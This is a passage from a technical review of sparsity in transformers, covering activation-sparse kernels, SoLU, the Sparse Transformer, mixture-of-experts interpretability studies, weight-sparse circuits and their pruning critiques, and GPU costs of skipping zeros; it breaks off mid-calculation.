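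The first kernel computes all the gates with an ordinary dense multiplication, split into small tiles. It packs each tile's nonzero values and their positions together before writing them to memory, which avoids a separate pass over the data to find the zeros. A second kernel goes through the packed list, loads uₙ and dₙ for only the active neurons, and adds up their terms.

To get more zeros, the researchers added a penalty on the average magnitude of the neurons' outputs. Without it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer per token. With the penalty they recommend, it used fewer than 30, so more than 99% of the values were zero. The table compares these sparse models with ordinary ones on H100 GPUs, with accuracy averaged over seven tasks.

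| Parameters | Forward pass | Training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.0% faster | 1.5% slower | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1B | 18.1% faster | 7.1% faster | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5B | 18.8% faster | 11.6% faster | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2B | 20.5% faster | 21.9% faster | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Part of the training gain at 2 billion parameters comes from fitting more text into memory at once.

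The speedups are modest for layers that are 99% zero. Computing the gates still requires a full multiplication, which is a third of the layer's arithmetic. If feed-forward layers do 80% of a model's arithmetic, skipping nearly all of the other two-thirds of those layers' arithmetic would still cut the model's total by about half. Much of that saving is evidently lost because the chip processes scattered neurons less efficiently than dense blocks.

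The number of zeros also varies between tokens. Within a layer, the token that activates the most neurons often activates more than ten times as many as the average token. Fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nlm", which usually have a predictable continuation, activate the fewest neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activate many. These counts show which tokens use the most computation, but Cetin and colleagues did not examine what individual neurons respond to.

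Another approach fits the zeros to a pattern that the chip already supports. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) uses the 2:4 pattern, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four adjacent values. Squared ReLU made the layers' activations 84 to 98% sparse. If 90% of values are zero and the zeros fall at random, only about one group in 270 has too few zeros, so enforcing the pattern changes little. Feed-forward layers ran up to 1.3 times as fast in both the forward and backward passes. However, the chip can skip only two zeros in each group, so further sparsity doesn't make the multiplication faster.

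### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function for the sake of readability. They wanted active neurons to suppress their neighbours, so that a feature would do better on one neuron than spread over several. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the concentrated one into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the spread-out one into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. The suppressed values are small but rarely exactly zero, so a chip can't skip them. Using SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

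By itself, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm after it, and the resulting models matched ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters. (In the larger models, no single chip holds all of a layer's neurons, so they applied the softmax and the LayerNorm separately to the neurons on each chip. In informal tests this made little difference.)

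To measure readability, three of the researchers looked at passages on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35% with the usual activation function to about 60% with SoLU. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the usual model and the SoLU model, so the activation function accounts for only part of the gain.

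The LayerNorm is also the main reason to doubt the result. It divides a vector by its standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a constant has no effect on the output. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature to a quarter of its size, LayerNorm scales it back up, and later layers can read it as before. The denominator of the softmax therefore cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The evaluators saw activations before the LayerNorm, where features spread across many neurons look negligible, but the rest of the network uses the values after it.

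Elhage and colleagues checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check covered one neuron and was not blinded, but its result is consistent with superposition returning through weak activations. The researchers concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read and may hide others.

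They later added a note doubting their measure as well. A neuron's strong activations can have a single meaning even when its weak ones don't, especially in a network designed to make strong activations easy to interpret.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, imposed a hard limit instead. In each feed-forward layer of their model, only the eight largest activations survive:

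MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)), with K = 8

One language model, built as a test case for interpretability tools, was trained on simple children's stories. It has five layers and 256 channels, with 8,192 neurons per layer. Only eight neurons in each layer, or one in 1,024, are active on a token. The rest output exactly zero, and no LayerNorm follows inside the layer to magnify small values. During training, the researchers reset any neuron that almost never fired.

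They tested 100 randomly chosen neurons much as Quirke and colleagues tested binary features. A language model described each neuron, then used its description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
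| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |

The dense models also use ReLU, so the zeros it produces on its own were not enough to make most of their neurons readable. Judging by the comparison at equal width, most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons. Part of it may come from the test itself, because when a neuron fires on only one token in a thousand, the text that activates it is easy to tell apart from random text that doesn't.

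The researchers also looked for small groups of neurons that could produce a prediction on their own. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons, including one that tracks a character's hunger, were enough to retain 95% of that probability. When the researchers made this neuron's activation strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough, with a median of 12.

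Language models can have small circuits without special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons in ordinary language models give as sparse a description of computations as SAE features do. A short list of neurons is still easier to follow if each one has a clear meaning.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that promote words for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. This is direct evidence, in a model trained on real sentences, that compressing a wide sparse layer of readable neurons into a narrow dense one produces polysemantic neurons.

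The price of sparsity is width. Across 35 models, the loss approximately followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per channel. By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The chip must also compute inputs for all the neurons before it can pick the top eight, so a wider layer costs more time unless something predicts the winners. Whether the formula holds for large models is unknown. (OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers limit activations too, but their main constraint is on the weights.)

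### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σⱼ gⱼEⱼ(x)

where Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and gⱼ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts it did not pick. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so about 94% of the layer's neurons do nothing. The router chooses before any expert runs, and the zeros come in whole blocks. A chip can therefore collect the tokens assigned to an expert and process them with dense multiplications.

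Routing could also reduce superposition, because features that go to different experts cannot interfere with each other. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it stored per dimension. The dense network reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

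Chaudhari and colleagues call the networks with many experts more monosemantic, but they mean that these networks have less superposition. Features that don't overlap can still lie between the neuron axes, and each neuron then responds to several of them.

### Neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied single neurons in 12 full-sized language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language, they trained a classifier that used only a few neurons as input. The classifiers did better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones, and the gap was widest when they used just one neuron. The gap was also larger for models that used a smaller share of their experts. The classifiers also did better on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, than on a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same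 family.

The method favours MoE models in two ways. Each expert's classifier is tested only on tokens routed to that expert, so the tokens are already partly sorted. Herbst and colleagues also report the best result across all layers and experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this is the best of 6,144 experts, compared with 48 candidates in a dense model with as many layers. The results show that MoE models contain some very clean neurons, but not that a typical neuron is clean.

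Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron by the size of its contribution on text from fields such as medicine, mathematics and code, then kept the top 6.25% for each field. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15 to 24%. The neurons for one field are spread across many experts, which are also used for other fields. A neuron specialised for medical text may still respond to many unrelated things within medicine.

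### Experts as readable units

Interpreting whole experts would take much less work than interpreting neurons. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each contributed most. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 when a second model used them to recognise new examples. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to Iranian provinces and counties.

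Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *RouterInterp*. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped those features by meaning. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 in one group. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for features chosen at random. Experts are more coherent than random sets of features, but each one handles many unrelated topics.

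Both teams studied OLMoE, so different models can't fully explain the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the 20 passages where it contributed most. This method has the same weakness as the SoLU test, because an expert may have one clear role in those passages and several others elsewhere.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that efficiency may be one cause of the mixing. MoE training usually penalizes uneven use of the experts to keep all of them busy. If a batch of text covers only a few topics, the penalty pushes tokens on the same topic towards different experts. The argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many topics. A second possible cause is that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert.

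Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found more order in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained an SAE on a layer's output and used the fact that the output is a sum over experts. Before the SAE's nonlinearity, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ(wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

so each expert's share can be calculated exactly. In the three layers they examined, one or two experts supplied most of the large contributions to 85 to 93% of features. In layer 30, one expert mainly handles Java and Android code, while another handles web pages.

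This is compatible with Lasy and colleagues' result. The SAE has about a million features and the layer has 128 experts, so at layer 30 an expert is a main contributor to roughly 9,000 features. These features may share a theme and still fall into many distinct groups, so an expert's label is more like a broad topic than the meaning of a single neuron.

### Sparsity adopted for speed

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) directly compares several of these designs in small transformers trained on records of chess games, where the board position provides an objective standard for judging the neurons. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the whole board. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

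| Feed-forward layer | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch (standard MoE) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU scored below GELU on both measures, even though it outputs zero for all negative inputs. But in a separate set of runs, Yang and colleagues found that ReLU or a TopK limit usually improved coverage, especially in larger models, so the effect of ReLU alone is uncertain. SoLU, which its designers built for readability, did worst on reconstruction.

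The standard MoE, with a router trained only for performance, clearly beat the dense models. Some of its lead may come from its width of 16,384 neurons per layer, four times that of the dense models. This leaves more neurons to choose from when measuring coverage, and widening a dense layer also raised coverage. But MoE models provide this width with little extra computation, so a design adopted for speed still made single neurons more informative.

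The researchers designed MoE-X with ReLU inside the experts and a router that favours experts likely to have few active neurons. Switching the experts from GELU to ReLU cut the number of nonzero values from about 4,091 to 166 and accounted for most of the gain in reconstruction, from 0.734 to 0.829. Coverage hardly changed.

The best evidence for readable neurons comes from small networks whose designers limited neuron activity to make the neurons easier to interpret. MoE models offer weaker evidence that sparsity adopted for speed can also help interpretability. Nobody seems to have shown the same benefit for ReLU layers in ordinary language models.

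Cetin and colleagues' models would be a good place to look for readable neurons. About 0.5% of their neurons are active on an average token, compared with 16% in the same model without the sparsity penalty and 0.1% in the Sparse Transformer. The penalty also closely resembles the one Bricken and colleagues used to train their SAE. The Sparse Transformer differs mainly in width, with 32 neurons per channel, far more than an ordinary feed-forward layer has. If readable neurons need that much width, a penalty chosen for speed may leave a layer with few active neurons that still mix several meanings.

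## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

In Korznikov and colleagues' model, only eight neurons per layer are active on a token, but each still reads from and writes to all 256 channels. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Many features in these models lie on single channels or neurons, and a person can draw some of the computations in full as a small diagram.

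The researchers chose this constraint only to make the models easier to interpret. The zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix, which modern GPUs handle inefficiently, and the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

### Why few connections favour single channels

Suppose one neuron writes a concept to the residual stream and ten later neurons read it. If the concept occupies 100 channels, the writer needs 100 nonzero weights and the readers need 1,000. If it occupies one channel, the total is 11. Using fewer nonzero weights has no benefit in a dense network, because its matrices contain all those weights anyway. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, putting the concept on one channel leaves more weights for other concepts, so training should favour it. Training should also favour representing a concept with one neuron rather than several, since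 each neuron needs its own input and output weights.

The constraint also breaks the rotation symmetry of the residual stream. Rotating the stream by R turns a layer's input matrix W_in into W_in Rᵀ. A neuron that reads a single channel has one nonzero entry in its row of W_in, but after a random rotation nearly every entry in that row is nonzero. The rotated model computes the same function but violates the limit on nonzero weights, so the residual channels form a privileged basis by design.

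The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes the goal of activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, from that of circuit sparsity, where most features have no connection to most others. Setting most weights to zero guarantees circuit sparsity if the neurons and channels are the features, but researchers have to test whether they are.

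### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

Most of the models have 8 layers and 2,048 channels. They learned from Python code that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models had written.

In each training step, AdamW first updates every weight, including those at zero. The program then keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are 0.50, −0.06, 0 and 0. If the update changes them to 0.49, −0.05, 0.01 and −0.07, the program keeps 0.49 and −0.07, so the second weight becomes zero and the fourth becomes nonzero. The program keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, and the limit also applies to biases and the embedding tables. To reduce the number of dead neurons, the program leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights.

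The model starts dense. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, and then stays at its target. Sparser models need higher learning rates, so the program divides the rate by the square root of the number of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues also imposed mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, the model keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. This applies to the neurons, to queries, keys and values, and to what a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself. Some activation sparsity made circuits smaller for a given model quality, but too much made them larger. The model also has a dense table that adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current token, so the few nonzero weights elsewhere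 don't have to store common token pairs.

Adam probably contributes less to the alignment with channels here than in ordinary models. The researchers set its constant ε to 0.1 instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. If most gradients are much smaller than 0.1, dividing by √v + ε is nearly the same as dividing every update by 0.1, so Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. The alignment would then come almost entirely from the limit on nonzero weights.

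Kurtosis in the residual stream rises as the weights become sparser, but better evidence comes from looking at what the channels do.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. One task is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

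They describe the network as nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or one channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performs it, replacing the activation xᵢ of node i with

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ, where mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0 and 0 otherwise

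Here x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training data. A node with mᵢ = 1 works normally, and one with mᵢ = 0 is stuck at its average, a treatment known as mean ablation. The same choice applies to every prompt and every token. The program learns the numbers τᵢ by minimising

task loss + c · Σ mᵢ

so it pays a price c for each node it keeps. For the step from 0 to 1, the backward pass uses the same kind of substitute gradient as Quirke and colleagues' binary features. The target loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

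The researchers then count the edges between the surviving nodes and use the geometric mean of this count over the 20 tasks to measure interpretability. This measure is based on the assumption that smaller circuits are easier for people to understand.

### Smaller circuits in weaker models

At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model. Part of the difference may follow directly from the sparsity constraint, because circuit size is the number of nonzero weights between the nodes that remain after pruning. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse model has perhaps a handful.

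Conversely, when Gao and colleagues ablated only the few nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

For a given total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero ones makes circuits smaller and easier to read but worsens predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and predictions, because training has more positions to choose from and each neuron has fewer connections. Longer training also improves predictions but usually makes the circuits larger. The researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

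Removing weights after training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### Closing a string

The simplest circuit that the researchers traced by hand has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It closes a string with the quotation mark that matches the opening one, in cases where the opening mark follows a bracket, as in `print("hello`. The tokenizer treats the bracket and the opening mark as one token.

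OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the token's embedding puts double quotes on one residual channel and single quotes on another. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One detects quotes and is positive for both kinds. The other helps classify the type, with a positive signal for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. Each neuron writes its result to a separate channel.

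An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector channel as its key and the type channel as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends most to the opening quote, where the key is large. Suppose the attention score there is 6 and the scores of nine other tokens are 0. The softmax gives the quote a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or about 0.98. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote, and near 0 elsewhere, the head's output is about 0.98 or −0.98. The head writes this to a fifth channel, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

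One count that fits the published totals has four edges from the two embedding channels to the two neurons, two from the neurons to the channels they write, two from those channels to the key and the value, and one from the value to the output channel. The query needs no incoming edge because it is constant. Gao and colleagues checked this simplification by fixing the query at one value on all their training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026. Removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147.

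The output channel also has the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, the head's output to this channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. This residual channel is both axis-aligned and readable, though the researchers picked it as a particularly clean example.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers therefore hope that a person could discover such a circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

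### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines these into a value that is large at opening brackets. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends to all tokens equally and outputs the average of that value over the context. It writes the average to channel 1249, which represents how deeply the list is nested.

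A head in layer 4 turns this depth into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the depth as its query and attends to an attention sink by default. Other tokens outscore the sink only when the depth is large enough. The head then writes to channel 1079, which makes the model produce two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to measure nesting depth because the result also depends on the list's length. If each opening bracket contributes 1, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length has 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and the unpruned model did. They also caused the opposite error by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat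 list. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long nested lists.

These predictions are stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have predicted such a specific failure. But the diagram leaves out a lot. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers omitted another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges, because they judged that these mostly amplified signals already in the circuit. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task.

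The researchers could only partly explain how the model tracks a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. A later head uses that name to find the definition and fetch the type.

### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models take too much compute to replace dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an already trained four-layer dense model, connecting the two with a bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual vector into the sparse model's channels, and a decoder, which translates back. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's channels.

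Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also runs hybrids that take their early layers from one model and their later layers from the other, and penalises them when their predictions differ from the dense model's. Each hybrid switches models only once, because testing every mixture of layers would take too long.

To test a bridge, the researchers took a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They computed how its activation would change if the mark were single instead of double, and used the bridge to turn that change into a vector in the dense model. Adding the vector made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", raised the probability of a colon at the end of a line, though by less.

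The bridge maps one sparse channel to a direction that may involve every dense channel, so the sparse channel can be used to interpret a direction that isn't visible in any single dense coordinate. Two examples in a small model are only preliminary evidence. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, which makes shared mechanisms more plausible but doesn't prove that they exist.

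### Nodes with several meanings or several values

Even with so few connections, many nodes are not monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. A small amount of superposition may be useful to a network. The models may also be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

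A node can also be hard to explain if the exact size of its activation matters. To see how often it does, Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a step function:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

so that the node could take only the values ℓ and r. Many tasks survived this treatment, but not all, and the results were noisy. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally tolerated it better. So did models with more nonzero weights at a fixed total size, even though their circuits are larger. The two measures of readability therefore disagree about whether extra sparsity helps.

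A node can fail this test and still be interpretable. One node in the bracket circuit takes one value outside any list, a second inside a flat list and a third inside a nested list. A person can describe this behavior in a sentence, even though two values can't represent it.

### Readable but unfaithful circuits

A pruned circuit may perform a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, with size now measured in nodes instead of edges. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits.

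Drori then looked for signs that pruning can create mechanisms that the full model doesn't have. One task asks for the pronoun that matches a name, as in "when mia was at the park, she". Drori replaced this task with a meaningless version in which the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The full model would not be expected to do this, yet pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

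Pruned circuits for real tasks also differ from the full model. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no queries or keys for that head, so the head attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still works because the head's remaining values are large at names and tiny elsewhere. In another circuit, a node that responds to male names in the full model responds to female names after pruning.

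The most telling experiment uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting a pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model can't be relying on that shortcut, because it gets 81% of sentences right when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

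Normalization may let pruned circuits perform a task without computing it as the full model does. If pruning shrinks the final residual vector to a fifth of its length, normalization scales the remainder up fivefold, so a few weak contributions can determine the output. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so normalization does not fully explain the problem.

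Drori set removed nodes to zero, an important difference from Gao and colleagues, who set them to their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. This surprised a commenter on the post, who referred to "our experiments" and had generally found smaller circuits with averages. The same commenter praised the evidence that nodes change their behaviour. Another commenter argued that removing many nodes at once lets a search pick harmful and helpful removals that cancel out, and proposed having an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to remove. No fuller reply appears to exist.

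Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, a circuit should still work when each supposedly irrelevant node takes its value from some other text, not just when the node is set to its average. In early tests, they found this standard much harder to meet.

The criticism applies most strongly to the 16-fold figure, which depends on automatic pruning. It applies less to the quote and bracket circuits, because the researchers also tested parts of their explanations on the full model. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed but takes no position on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

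### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning the model to a task. They set one weight in a feed-forward layer to zero, left the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded where its predictions changed on text like its training data. From the most affected passages, a language model generated 100 short Python functions, each a hypothesis about when the weight matters. For example, one function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from".

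To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function returns true, then only where it returns false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the function is true undoes 0.00036 of this, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.00004, the inverse is 0.1. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. The second condition rules out functions that succeed by being true almost everywhere.

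The table shows what percentage of sampled nonzero weights passed the test on a new piece of text, and what percentage passed a stricter test based on the average over ten pieces.

| Model | Weights | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
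| Pythia-70M | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models did not change. The method also favours sparse models to some extent. A dense model spreads its computation across far more weights, so removing one weight usually changes the loss too little to measure reliably. Sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

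Examining a neuron's individual weights can reveal more than examining the neuron as a whole. One neuron in the code model that fires on numbers has only nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit ones. The label "detects digits" is correct for the whole neuron but leaves out these differences between its weights.

The functions can describe only patterns in nearby tokens. One weight in the quote-closing circuit keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best function for this weight that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when functions could also use up to eight previous tokens. Weights that respond to meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would fail the test even if people could describe them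 easily. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the code model failed the stricter test.

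## Chips and kernels that skip zeros

Gao and colleagues report a 100- to 1,000-fold compute overhead for training and running weight-sparse transformers. The overhead arises partly because a GPU ordinarily takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still describes weight-sparse training as requiring substantially more compute than ordinary training. How much of this overhead a better chip could remove depends on how chips multiply matrices and how much of the training procedure is sparse.

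### Dense tiles and scattered weights

A GPU keeps a model's weights in a large, fairly slow memory and does its arithmetic on data in a small, fast memory on the chip. A kernel for dense matrices copies a rectangular tile of neighbouring numbers into the fast memory, and the Tensor Cores multiply that tile while the kernel copies the next one. A single instruction can handle a multiplication as large as 128 by 256.

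This works well because the chip can fetch neighbouring numbers together efficiently and reuse each one many times. In a layer with 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons, each channel's value enters 8,192 multiplications.

Scattered zeros remove both advantages. With one nonzero weight in 1,000, a tile of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero ones, so practically no tile is empty and the kernel can't skip any. It has to either fetch mostly zeros or fetch each nonzero weight separately, along with an index for its position. Each channel's value is also used in only about eight multiplications instead of 8,192, so the kernel fetches far more data per multiplication.

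The GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, called CUDA cores, can handle scattered weights, but they are much slower. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores at 16 bits and about 60 trillion everywhere else. If a matrix has N weights and a fraction p of them are nonzero, the times are proportional to

dense: N / 989, sparse: pN / 60

so skipping zeros pays only if p is below 60/989, or about 6%. That assumes free indexing and CUDA cores running at full speed. Gao and colleagues found that the real crossover is below 1%. At 1% the ideal calculation gives the CUDA cores a sixfold advantage, so indexing and irregular memory access must use up at least that much. If the loss is no smaller at 0.1%, the CUDA cores would be at most ten times as fast as the Tensor Cores on a matrix with a thousandth of the useful work.

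### Training steps that stay dense

Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications of equal size. Two use the sparse weights, and the third computes the gradient of the weights from dense activations and dense gradients. Even if the first two took no time, the layer would train only three times as fast.

Nearly all the entries of this gradient go unused, because so few weights are nonzero after each update. But a zero weight can become nonzero again, so the program has to compute the entries before it can determine which ones it needs. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating the choice of which weights to keep, or spreading it over many steps.

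Adam adds to the problem by storing two running averages for every position in the matrix, or 2,000 numbers for each surviving weight at the highest sparsity. The researchers tried keeping averages only for the most important positions, but this hurt training. Another option is plain SGD, which stores no averages. Switching to it may be a smaller change here than in ordinary models, because the researchers' large ε already makes Adam behave much like SGD with momentum.

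Selecting the largest weights and activations also takes significant time. PyTorch, the standard software library, does it by sorting. It is faster to guess a threshold, count how many values exceed it, and adjust the guess until the count is right. To save time, Gao and colleagues also tried an approximate method that selects the largest values within separate buckets. In some early experiments, the buckets lined up with the rows of the weight matrices. This imposed an unintended pattern on the zeros, limiting the connections the network could form, and made training worse.

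The training schedule matters too. Because the models usually become sparse only gradually, over the first half of training, the share of nonzero weights averages about 25% over the whole run. A perfect zero-skipping chip would then do

(0.25 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

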